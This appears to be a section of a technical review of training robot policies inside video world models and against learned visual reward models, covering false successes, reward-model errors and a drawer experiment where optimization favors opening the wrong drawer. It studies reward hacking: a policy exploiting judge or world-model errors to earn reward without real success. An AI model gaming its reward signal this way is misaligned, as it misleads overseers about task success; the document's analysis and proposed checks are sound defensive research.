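On a Franka arm, Xu and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, a model that predicts video from robot commands. It has no value output, so they measured whether the predicted final image was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. With $\hat z(a)$ for the compressed prediction, $\phi(y^{+})$ and $\phi(y^{-})$ for the compressed recordings of success and failure, and $d$ for the mean squared distance, the score is

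$$s(a)=d\big(\hat z(a),\phi(y^{-})\big)-d\big(\hat z(a),\phi(y^{+})\big) .$$

A positive score for failing commands counts as visual optimism. Any such error lies in the predicted outcome, since no reward head is involved.

The task was to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. In one round of replays at the highest severity, all ten attempts failed for each of insufficient grip, premature release and carry slip, while every attempt with wrist tilt succeeded. In the simulator, wrist tilt had been among the more harmful changes and carry slip the least.

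The baseline trained on 31 successful recordings, and CureWM trained on those plus 90 failed replays and 24 successful ones. Over two evaluations, the baseline predicted success for 27 of 30 failing sequences (90%), compared with 10 (33%) for CureWM and 12 for a second repaired model. When the baseline was also trained on the 24 successful replays, it still predicted success for all 15 failures in the first evaluation. More variety among successes was therefore not enough, though CureWM still had more than twice as many distinct recordings as this expanded baseline.

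The 90% figure probably overstates how often the videos would convince a person. Three volunteers watched predictions for the 15 failures in the first evaluation without knowing which model had produced them. Before the repair, when the model had adapted to the scene but received no further training, a majority of the volunteers judged 8 of the 15 to show a success, while the distance measure counted 13. After the repair, the majority judged none to be successful, while the distance measure counted 6. The volunteers did not rate the baseline.

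The repair did not carry over from cups to cubes. Training on failed attempts to pick up a cube slightly improved predictions for cubes, but starting that training from the model repaired on cups gave no benefit.

### Effects on robot control

Better predictions did not improve control in these experiments. Across the four LIBERO groups, the published Cosmos Policy completed 98.65% of tasks, the baseline 96.80%, and CureWM 96.55%.

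The losses were larger in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. After 5,000 training steps with altered grasping motions, successes out of 30 attempts fell from 28 to 17 for opening a drawer and from 30 to 23 for closing a double door. Most of the loss disappeared with longer training. With drawer and door replays added, there were 25 successes for the drawer and 26 for the door after 5,000 steps. The replays also raised the AUROC for detecting failures in drawer and door attempts from 0.634 to 0.839.

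One likely cause is that Cosmos Policy predicts commands with the same network that predicts outcomes. When it trains on a failed replay, it also learns to reproduce the failing commands. Removing the command-prediction loss for failed replays restored the door task to 30 out of 30 and brought the drawer task to 20, but it cut the value gap from 0.067 to 0.031. A system with a separate policy and reward head would not have this conflict.

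Xu and colleagues also used the predicted values to choose the best of several proposed command sequences. This is the closest the study comes to optimizing against the model, and it produced no statistically significant improvement in task success. They did not test whether the repaired model ranks different policies correctly.

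## False successes when large robot policies are trained in video world models

A vision-language-action policy is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. These policies usually learn by imitation first. Reinforcement learning can then improve them, but it needs more attempts than a real arm can make, so several research groups train the policies in a world model that generates future camera frames. A separate network, called the judge here, classifies the generated video as a success or a failure. It has the same role as a reward head but takes images as input instead of a latent state.

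Generated video suits these policies because they have learned from large collections of real images. Zhu, Yan and colleagues argue in *WMPO* (2026) that a policy cannot apply that visual knowledge directly to the compressed states of a Dreamer-style model.

### From a starting image to a false success

In WMPO, the training program takes four frames from a real starting situation. The policy outputs eight commands, and the video model generates the eight frames that should follow. The policy then reads the newest frames and outputs eight more commands, and the cycle repeats until the video reaches a maximum length. At the end, the judge labels the whole video 1 for success or 0 for failure.

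The video model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into frames. The noise differs each time, so the same commands can produce different videos.

A failed motion can receive a reward of 1 either through a dynamics error, when the video shows a lift that would not happen in reality, or through a reward error, when the judge marks an accurate video of a leaning cup as a success.

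*WoVR* uses "hallucination" for any systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. The paper attributes hallucination to prediction errors that accumulate over a rollout and to the policy's drift toward commands that are rare in the video model's training data.

Sharp, smooth video offers little protection against false successes. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish coherence between frames from consistency in the world they depict. A hallucinated lift can be perfectly coherent from frame to frame. Common measures of video quality compare whole frames or their overall statistics, so they can miss errors in the few pixels that determine whether an attempt counts as a success.

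Errors in the video model and errors in the judge can also combine. Many video models keep the first real frame as a fixed reference so that the scene does not drift. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* that, on unfamiliar tasks, their model sometimes put objects back in their original positions late in the video. These "ghosts" disrupted both the predicted motion and the judge's assessments. Adding increasing noise to the reference frame over the rollout removed the ghosts in the published examples.

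### How group-relative optimization uses the label

Zhu and colleagues, the *WoVR* team, and Wang and colleagues all train with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The program generates a group of $G$ rollouts from the same starting image and compares them with one another, so it needs no value head. Rollout $i$ with label $R_i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

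As in PPO, the program limits the size of each policy update.

This formula gives rare successes a large weight. If four of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. A single false success on a hard task therefore influences the policy more than each genuine success on an easier task.

The programs also discard groups in which all labels agree, because they contain nothing to compare. Suppose the policy fails from some starting position in all eight rollouts. The group should then be discarded, but a single false success keeps it in training, and everything the policy learns from it is wrong. If the judge labels 2% of failures as successes, this happens to about 15% of such groups.

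Once every rollout in a group counts as a success, real or not, the program discards the group and stops training from that position, which can also hide exploitation.

### Does a trained success classifier prevent reward hacking?

Zhu and colleagues present their judge as a way to avoid reward hacking. It is a small video classifier for eight-frame clips. Its positive training examples are the final clips of successful real attempts, and its negatives are earlier clips from those attempts and clips from failed ones. Most of the attempts, 128 or 1,280 of them, come from the policy before optimization. This is an advantage over the DiWA classifier, whose training data included no failed policy attempts.

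During policy training, the classifier slides along the generated video and reports a success if any clip scores above a threshold. One misjudged clip is therefore enough for a false success, but staying in the misjudged pose adds no reward.

The only direct evidence for the claim is that the classifier's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.95 on every task. Zhu and colleagues do not specify the test data or whether the score applies to clips or to whole attempts. They also do not compare the classifier with another judge, or compare imagined success with true success during training.

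An F1 score of 0.95 still allows many errors. On an assembly task with three parts, the starting policy succeeded in 19.5% of attempts. If the test attempts had the same success rate and the classifier missed no successes, an F1 of 0.95 would mean a precision of 0.90, and 2.6% of failures would be classified as successes. About 19% of groups with eight failures would then contain at least one false success. These figures are the worst case for that score, but only before optimization starts to favor the motions that the classifier misjudges.

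The score also covers only one of the two ways a false success can arise. The real-robot task was to fit a square block onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance. In one published example, the real block jams at the last moment but the predicted video doesn't show the jam, so even a perfect judge would have rewarded the video. Zhu and colleagues describe such cases as relatively rare on their validation data but give no rate.

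The true success rates are better evidence. Across four simulated tasks, the average rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 real attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280. Direct preference optimization, an offline method that learned from the same attempts without a world model, reached 37.3% and 42.4%. On the real robot, success rose from 53% to 70% over 30 trials, or about five more successes. Zhu and colleagues obtained these gains without the imitation penalty that DiWA needed. False successes evidently did not dominate training on these tasks, but the experiments do not show that the classifier was the reason.

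A later test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the classifier's training data matter a lot. They trained a classifier of the same type on only ten successful demonstrations per group of tasks. It accepted almost nothing at the original threshold of 0.9, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5. Policies trained with this classifier performed worse on average than before training.

### Varied data for a frozen world model

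*World4RL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the dynamics errors. The team trained a diffusion world model on 230 recorded attempts for each of six simulated tasks, then froze it. For each task, 50 attempts were expert demonstrations, 150 came from the imitation policy, and 30 came from a policy that chose commands at random.

The random attempts show the model what happens after unusual commands, even though they seem useless as demonstrations of the task. Most of them presumably fail, so they may also counteract the tendency of models trained mainly on successes to predict success too often.

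In a single example chosen for illustration, the researchers gave several models the commands from a failed attempt to pull a cup. Three rival models, including DiWA's, generated a success, while World4RL's predicted the failure.

The judge is an image classifier that scores each predicted frame. According to the paper's text, the classifier is trained on both demonstrations and attempts by the imitation policy, but the published algorithm lists only the demonstrations. Without the policy's attempts, the training data would contain no failed attempts. Jiang and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy.

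World4RL updates its policy with PPO instead of GRPO. The policy draws each command from a normal distribution, and World4RL limits exploration by capping the standard deviation at 1, whereas a common setting allows about 7.4. Like an imitation penalty, the cap keeps commands near those in the world model's training data, but it limits only the spread, so the mean can still drift during training.

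In simulation, average true success rose from 51.5% to 67.5%, compared with 59.8% for DiWA's method. On a Franka arm, the policy succeeded in 72 of 120 attempts (60%) before training and 112 (93%) afterward, according to the per-task counts for six tasks. The published average for the starting policy is 68.3%, which does not match these counts. Each task always started from the same arrangement of objects, so the real-robot results are weak evidence of how the policy would perform with other arrangements.

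Removing either the random attempts or the cap lowered performance on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. They published these results only as curves and did not count false successes, so it is unclear whether the policies got worse because they exploited the model or because they learned from poorer predictions.

### Shorter rollouts and a world model that follows the policy

*WoVR* adds two measures during policy training. The first starts some imagined rollouts partway through the task, near the point where the policy tends to fail. The video model receives the first frame of a real attempt and the last four frames before that point, so it does not have to generate the whole approach to the grasp, during which errors could build up. In the published illustration, a rollout from the beginning ends in a hallucinated success, while one started just before the likely failure point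 correctly ends in failure.

The other measure is to update the world model after the policy changes. The researchers first train the video model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy for each group of ten LIBERO tasks. After a round of policy training, they run the improved policy for 1,000 more attempts, retrain the video model on them and continue.

Their ablation covers two of the LIBERO groups and starts from a policy trained on one demonstration per task.

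| Version | Average true success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% |
| No update, 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| No update, 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| Update, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 79.7% |
| Update and rollouts from critical moments | 82.5% |

The second and third rows show that 1,000 more attempts by the original policy added only 1.7 points. Collecting those 1,000 attempts with the improved policy instead added 6.7 points, so the update contributed 5.0 points at an equal amount of data. Starting some rollouts at critical moments added 2.8 points. However, most of the improvement over the starting policy was present without the update.

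Of the results in these video-model studies, the training curves come closest to showing exploitation as it happens. Before the update, success in the world model can keep rising while success in the test environment lags behind. The two agree better after the update. Like the AntMaze curves, these curves do not separate dynamics errors from reward errors.

*WoVR* again uses a small image classifier as the judge. The paper also tests a large vision-language model that rates progress on a scale from 0 to 10. With the larger model, policies learned faster at first but ended with similar success rates, and generating rollouts took about three times as long. This result favors the classifier, though two judges that lead to similar success rates may still make different mistakes.

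The same study also tested WMPO, a competing method. With 2,500 real attempts per group, average success across four LIBERO groups rose from 40.5% to 50.9% with WMPO and to 69.5% with *WoVR*. On the group with the longest tasks, success stayed at 13.8% with WMPO but rose to 35.8% with *WoVR*. On a Franka arm, average success was 51.1% before training, 64.5% with WMPO and 80.0% with *WoVR*. The researchers ran WMPO themselves, so its results may not be the best it can achieve, but its lack of improvement on the longest tasks fits the idea that errors build up over a rollout.

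### Replaying a success under different noise

Wang and colleagues train neither their world model nor their judge on attempts at the target tasks, which makes their problem harder. The judge, a general vision-language model called Qwen3-VL, answers five times, and an attempt counts as successful only if at least four of the answers are "success". Hallucinations are likely with so little relevant training data, so the researchers added a test they call dual-noise verification.

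Whenever the judge accepts a rollout, the program feeds the same commands into the world model again with fresh random noise. If the judge rejects the new video, the program sets the advantage of the original rollout to zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. If this happens to more than two rollouts in a group of eight, the program discards the group. Rollouts that the judge rejected the first time are not replayed. The replays make video generation take about 1.3 times as long.

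The check catches fewer false successes when the world model repeats the same error across videos. Let $q$ be the probability that the world model shows a success for a given sequence of commands that would really fail, and suppose the judge classifies every video correctly. The false success earns a reward with probability $q$ without the check and $q^2$ with it, because it then has to appear twice. If the model hallucinates the grasp in 20% of videos, the check lowers the reward rate from 20% to 4%. If it hallucinates the grasp in 95% of them, the rate only falls to about 90%, and an error that appears under every noise sample always passes.

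Training makes this limit more serious because the chance of passing still increases with $q$, so the policy can collect more reward by moving toward motions that the model consistently gets wrong. The second video also comes from the same network, with the same gaps in its training data, so it is not an independent check.

The check protects even less against reward errors. If both videos correctly show a leaning cup and the judge always wrongly labels a leaning cup a success, the two verdicts agree and the check misses the error. The replay helps only when the judge's verdicts are inconsistent, for example because the cup is partly hidden.

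Wang and colleagues compared judges in two versions of the world model, one trained without data from the target tasks and one trained with ten demonstrations per group of tasks. The table gives average true success across four LIBERO groups.

| Judge | No target data | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, for comparison | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations | 31.7% | 40.0% |
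| Robometer, a reward model trained on data that include the target tasks | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL with the noise check | 52.3% | 57.1% |

The check added 2.9 and 2.6 points. Each average comes from 2,000 test episodes, so the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 1.6 points, not counting variation between training runs. The check helped in all eight combinations of task group and world model, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. The gains were largest on the longest tasks, where unstable hallucinations have the most time to develop.

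Wang and colleagues also tested the judge on its own with about 10,000 real recordings per task group, where dynamics errors cannot occur. On LIBERO-Goal, Qwen3-VL had a precision of 61% and a recall of 25%, so nearly four in ten of the recordings it labelled as successes were failures. In the world model trained on ten demonstrations, the noise check added 0.2 points on this group, as one would expect if the judge was the main problem.

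On LIBERO-Goal, adding the ten demonstrations improved the world model's predicted video by every measure but lowered the final success rate from 60.2% to 58.4%. The same change raised the success rate on the other three groups.

The LIBERO-Object results are weak evidence of exploitation. True success rose from 46.4% to 53.2% after ten updates and fell back to 46.0% after twenty when training without the check in the world model with no target data. The researchers stopped there because longer training on this group tended to produce rollouts that all counted as successes. They do not specify which world models this applies to. If it applies to the one with no target data, imagined success was approaching 100% while more than half of the real attempts failed.

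The researchers trained a world model on general robot data and then on about four hours of free play with household objects. Using it raised a real arm's success on four new tasks from 60 to 86 out of 120 attempts. This shows the whole system can be useful, but the researchers did not repeat the real-robot experiment without the check.

### Scoring progress instead of completion

Researchers disagree about how long a rollout should be. Zhu and colleagues generate complete attempts because they consider rewards on short predictions hard to define and prone to reward hacking. In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that most video models are not reliable long enough to simulate a whole task, so they use shorter rollouts and do not judge whether the task was completed.

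RISE generates the result of one command sequence, or at most two in a row, and a value model scores how far the task has progressed in each predicted frame. For a sequence of $H$ commands from the current image $o_t$, the advantage is the average score of the predicted frames minus the current score:

$$A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}V(\hat o_{t+k})-V(o_t) .$$

The policy then learns which commands belong to high and low advantages, and on the robot it receives a request for the highest.

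Because the formula measures change, a policy gains nothing more by staying in an overrated pose. But leaving the pose to correct the mistake lowers the score, so the policy has no incentive to recover.

Yang and colleagues point out that a value model trained only to predict how much of an attempt has elapsed would be insensitive to subtle failures. They therefore add a second objective, based on recorded successes and failures, that assigns +1 to the end of a successful attempt and −1 to the end of a failed one. On a task where the robot sorts colored bricks from a moving conveyor belt, removing this objective reduced the rate of full success from 70% to 35%. The robot still picked and placed 98.75% of the bricks, but sorting accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. Having learned only the usual sequence of events, the model probably scores a brick placed in the wrong bin as progress.

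This ablation is unusually informative about reward errors because it kept the video model fixed. But its numbers are rough. All the full-success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts each, and the complete system scores 70% here but 85% on the same task in the main results.

Another experiment varied the share of recorded data in policy training. Full success fell from 50% when recorded data made up 60% of the mix to 5% when it made up 10%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy forgetting its original skills. A policy that exploited errors in the imagined data would produce the same result, so the experiment does not distinguish the two explanations.

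### When new attempts return to the world model

The systems also differ in when real attempts by the policy enter training, which determines how long an error can go uncorrected.

| System | Real attempts at the target tasks, beyond demonstrations | Measured effect of the defense on true success |
|---|---|---|
| WMPO (Zhu and colleagues) | 128 or 1,280, before policy training | No ablation of the judge |
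| World4RL (Jiang and colleagues) | 180 per simulated task, before policy training | Losses on two tasks without random attempts, shown as curves |
| *WoVR* | 1,500 per task group before policy training and 1,000 during it | 5.0 points from the update at equal data |
| Noise check (Wang and colleagues) | None | 2.9 and 2.6 points |

The effects are not directly comparable, since the tasks, starting policies and world models differ.

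World-VLA-Loop, a 2026 system, extends the approach of updating the world model together with the policy. Wang and colleagues class it as a closed-loop system, in which the policy and the world model train in alternation and the policy's new attempts feed back into the model. They also class RISE this way, but the RISE training loop that Yang and colleagues describe updates only the policy and runs entirely in imagination.

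A system that feeds new attempts back to the model is not strictly offline. This includes *WoVR*, which does so once, and an additional WMPO experiment that alternates between policy training and new batches of 128 attempts. Each round of policy training is still offline, and during it the policy can exploit errors in the judge or the video model as easily as in a fully offline system. This is also true of the last round, after which no new batch corrects the model.

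The new attempts correct different errors depending on which network is trained on them. A video model can learn from the recorded frames and commands alone, and a hallucinated grasp that the policy relies on will appear in this data as a miss. The judge also needs a success label for each new attempt. If only the video model is retrained, it may predict the leaning cup more accurately while the judge continues to reward the leaning cup.

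## Opening the wrong drawer: a policy optimized against a visual reward model

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in a physics simulator and rewarded it with a model that scores camera images. The simulator computes how the objects move, so no dynamics error can arise, and every false success comes from the reward model. Training is online, with each run collecting 5,040 new attempts, but one frozen reward model scores them all, as in the nut-assembly experiment. True success never rose in that experiment, whereas here the policy opened the drawer named in the instruction more often, though it also opened a different drawer more often.

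### Robometer and RoboReward

The experiment used two reward models designed for many robots and tasks. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Robometer takes an instruction and eight frames of an attempt, and for each frame it estimates progress between 0 and 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one does the task better. Using these comparisons, the researchers could train on failed attempts that have no progress labels. They also paired videos with instructions from other tasks and set the progress target for those pairs to 0.

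Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model that gives a video of a whole attempt one score, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. Most of their recordings show successes, so they created failures from them by cutting some videos short and changing the instructions for others. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot also served as a failed attempt to clean the pot. On 2,831 attempts with human-checked scores, the 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error among 22 models.

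Liang and colleagues had already found that the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward often gave a robot 5 out of 5 for handling the wrong object. They trained a policy on a real Franka arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table, and ended each attempt as soon as the reward model reported success. RoboReward reported 51 successes during training, only 6 of them real, a precision of 12%. Robometer reported 18, all real. The two counts presumably come from separate training runs, so they cover different attempts.

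True success still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, though it reached 85% with Robometer. A policy can therefore improve even when most of its rewarded attempts are failures. In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then cover the pot. RoboReward often gave the top score when the corn was dropped near the pot. Success stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer.

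### Two drawers open more often

Robometer did not keep its clean record on the drawer task. A simulated arm faces a cabinet and receives the instruction "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeds if that drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls it more than 20 mm further and the attempt fails, Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure. They read these outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward model does not receive.

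The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it with PPO on different rewards. The ground-truth reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's final success probability | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
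| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Ground truth | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

All five training runs with Robometer increased wrong-object failures, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The average increase was 9.2 points larger than with the ground-truth reward, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 13. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the reward explains the difference.

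The recipe in the third row subtracts up to one point per step, less when predicted progress is high, and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold but only 73% of successes did, and the failures passed it about 60 steps earlier. In *Dream to Remember*, ending a rollout early removed most of the advantage of a quick false success. But here every step carries a penalty, so ending early increases that advantage.

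Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting policy, which earlier training had exposed to both reward models. Optimizing this policy against Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Using a ground-truth reward instead raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6 points.

When attempts from the same starting situations are compared before and after training, 302 that had achieved nothing became successes over five runs, and another 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The policy made fewer attempts that achieved nothing, but the reward model did little to steer the attempts that replaced them toward the right drawer.

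The effect also appeared on hardware. Without further training, Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after ground-truth training. Success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, in the same order. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and ground-truth training has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points. Still, each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in at least 9 of its 40 trials, and no ground-truth policy did so in more than 5.

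The true success rate rose in every one of these experiments, so an engineer who monitored only that number would have missed what the comparison with a ground-truth run shows. A team that needs a learned reward usually has no such run to compare against.

### How an AUROC of 0.850 hides one of 0.539

Testing Robometer before training would also have been reassuring, because it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts. But it barely distinguished successes from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539, close to chance.

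Both figures are correct because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Let $S$ stand for successes, $W$ for wrong-object failures and $N$ for all other failures. Then

$$A_{S,\text{all failures}}=\lambda\,A_{S,W}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{S,N},\qquad \lambda=\frac{|W|}{|W|+|N|} .$$

The starting policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer separates these 352 failures, most of which show little movement of any drawer, from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850$. It would still have been 0.76 if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success.

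With the second starting policy, the ranking was reversed. Across that policy and the policies trained from it, a random success outscored a random wrong-object failure only 37% of the time, even though the overall AUROC was 0.813.

To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues rescored stored attempts under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every average score fell below 0.02, so Robometer's score does depend on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", both Robometer and RoboReward scored attempts that had opened the middle drawer higher on average than those that had opened the top one. Robometer's averages were 0.75 and 0.60, and RoboReward's were 4.91 and 4.83 on its five-point scale.

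The training data probably contribute to this. When Liang and colleagues compared videos of different tasks, Robometer ranked the video that matched the instruction higher in 97.6% of pairs. But two randomly chosen tasks usually differ in the action or the surroundings as well as the object, so a model can pass that test without locating the named drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

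The drawer experiment also shows the limits of benchmark scores, because a policy can learn a specific mistake while the average error and success rate both look good. In RoboReward, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 in three simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the policy's performance after training. They conclude that offline accuracy is an effective signal of later performance. The drawer experiment doesn't contradict this, since success rose there too.

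### Which outcomes does training favor?

A short calculation explains why both drawers open more often. Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces an attempt $\tau$, and let $R(\tau)$ be the reward model's score for it. Suppose training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

where the second term penalizes distance from the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one attempt to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ is the same for every attempt. That derivative is $R(\tau)-\beta\ln\frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}-\beta$. Solving for $p$ gives

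$$p^*(\tau)\;\propto\;p_0(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(R(\tau)/\beta\big).$$

Each attempt's new probability is its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The new share of each outcome is the sum of the new probabilities of the attempts that lead to it.

This example starts from a policy close to the real one, with 17% successes, 14% wrong-object failures and 69% other failures. It uses invented scores of 0.7 for every success, 0.65 for every wrong-object failure and 0.2 for every other failure, and an invented $\beta$ of 0.5.

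| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Factor $e^{R/0.5}$ | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.17 | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Wrong object | 0.14 | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 46% |

The reward model correctly scores success highest, but wrong-object failures still increase from 14% to 23% because they score well above the 0.2 that 69% of attempts receive.

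For weak optimization, meaning a large $\beta$, the formula simplifies to

$$p^*(c)\;\approx\;p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\bar R_c-\bar R}{\beta}\right],$$

where $\bar R_c$ is the average score of outcome $c$ and $\bar R$ is the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more frequent if it scores above the overall average, which is 0.348 in the example. In the actual experiment, Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32.

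A better starting policy can reverse the prediction. If 90% of attempts succeeded and the other two outcomes made up 5% each, the average would be about 0.67, so wrong-object failures, at 0.65, would fall below the average and become rarer.

The order of the top two scores matters more under stronger optimization. The next table keeps the original shares and lowers $\beta$. In the last column, wrong-object failures score 0.75 instead of 0.65.

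| $\beta$ | Success / wrong object / other, wrong object scores 0.65 | Success / wrong object / other, wrong object scores 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% / 23% / 46% | 29% / 27% / 44% |
| 0.1 | 65% / 33% / 2% | 42% / 57% / 1% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% / 0% | 9% / 91% / 0% |

In the middle column, wrong-object failures become common before successes replace them. In the last column, success rises at first and then collapses. A rising success rate is therefore consistent with either outcome.

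Luo and colleagues also observed the collapse in another series of experiments, in which they froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise inputs. In the two runs that combined Robometer with GRPO on the drawer task, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

The formula describes an ideal optimum that chooses among motions the starting policy already produces, but PPO can also create new ones. To test the formula against the main drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 starting attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over all eight Robometer runs, including three repetitions, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2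 points, so the formula predicted the direction of both changes but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures.

### Predicting the result of a stacking task

Luo and colleagues also made predictions before training, because explaining a known result is easier than predicting a new one. In their second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy is either blue or almost the same red as the target cube. In a wrong-object failure, the robot stacks the decoy.

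The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, labeled A or B here. When the researchers swapped the cubes, it tended to pick from the same position and so took the other cube. Robometer's scores also had a bias unrelated to the instruction. With the two red cubes, it scored stacks higher when the robot took the cube from position B, whichever cube that was.

In this task, moving away from one position means choosing the other, so a wrong stack replaces a correct one. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of a wrong stack and a correct stack.

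| Placement | Average score, wrong stack | Average score, correct stack | Average score, all attempts | Wrong stacks before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target at A, near-red decoy at B | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 20% → 69% |
| Target at B, near-red decoy at A | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 18% → 0% |
| Target at A, near-red or blue decoy at B | about 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 18% → 0% |

The rule predicted growth in the first placement only, and this was correct in all three tests. Success rose to 88% in the second placement and 84% in the third. The first two placements differ only in which cube lies where, so the same reward model can train a good policy or a bad one on tasks that look the same.

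In the third placement, the blue decoy appears in half the attempts. Robometer distinguishes blue from red well and gives blue stacks low scores. Because the policy chooses one position for both decoys, the low scores for blue also steered it away from the near-red decoy.

The table also shows that choosing the right comparison matters a great deal. Wrong stacks scored above the average of all attempts in every placement, so the rule that worked for the drawers would have given two false warnings here. Luo and colleagues avoided them because they had studied how the starting policy chose its cube. An engineer with a less familiar policy would have to study its choices too.

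### A check on the starting policy

The rule provides a test that an engineer can run before any optimization:

1. Run the starting policy, for 120 to 512 attempts in these studies.
2. Have the simulator or a person label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect them to become more frequent.

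The prediction was right in all nine full training studies to which Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those nine predictions before training. In the selector experiments, which provide a broader test, the predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes across 26 combinations of task, reward, training method and decoy. In the Robometer drawer runs among them, a version of the rule that needs no fitted $\beta$ correlated with the measured change at 0.80. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, which may seem a natural check, correlated at only 0.10.

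The check also reveals a warning sign on real images. When Luo and colleagues scored videos of the starting policy's hardware trials, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, higher than the averages for successes (0.34) and for all trials (0.10).

These results strongly support the check on these tasks, but all nine studies come from one team and cover one drawer task and one stacking task. The check also works only if someone names the failure in advance and the starting policy produces it often enough to estimate its average score. The wrong drawer met both conditions, with 72 examples in 512 attempts. A motion that occurs in 1% of attempts, like the leaning cup in the earlier example, has about a 30% chance of never appearing in 120 attempts, and one or two examples would give a poor estimate of its average score.

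To use this check, an offline project would need to run one batch of real trials before policy training. People can label 120 videos by hand. The derivation does not depend on what the reward model takes as input, so the check should also work for a reward head that takes latent states. But real trials would test the head only on real states. To cover predicted states, the engineer would also have to label and score imagined rollouts of the starting policy.

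### Scoring the attempt with the other objects put back

If the check gives a warning, optimizing more gently is not enough. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures rose by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 training iterations. Stopping early, or using a stronger imitation penalty as in DiWA, would limit the improvement as well as the harm.

Luo and colleagues also tried to correct the score by subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes in about 81% of pairs, worse than the original score, because the top-drawer instruction raised the scores of successes rather than failures.

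The successful repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After an attempt ends, the program restores the saved simulator state at each of the eight frames. It moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, and leaves the robot and the named object as they were in that frame. It then renders new images and gives them to the same Robometer with the same instruction. If the attempt opened the upper drawer, the new images show the arm moving in front of an unchanged cabinet.

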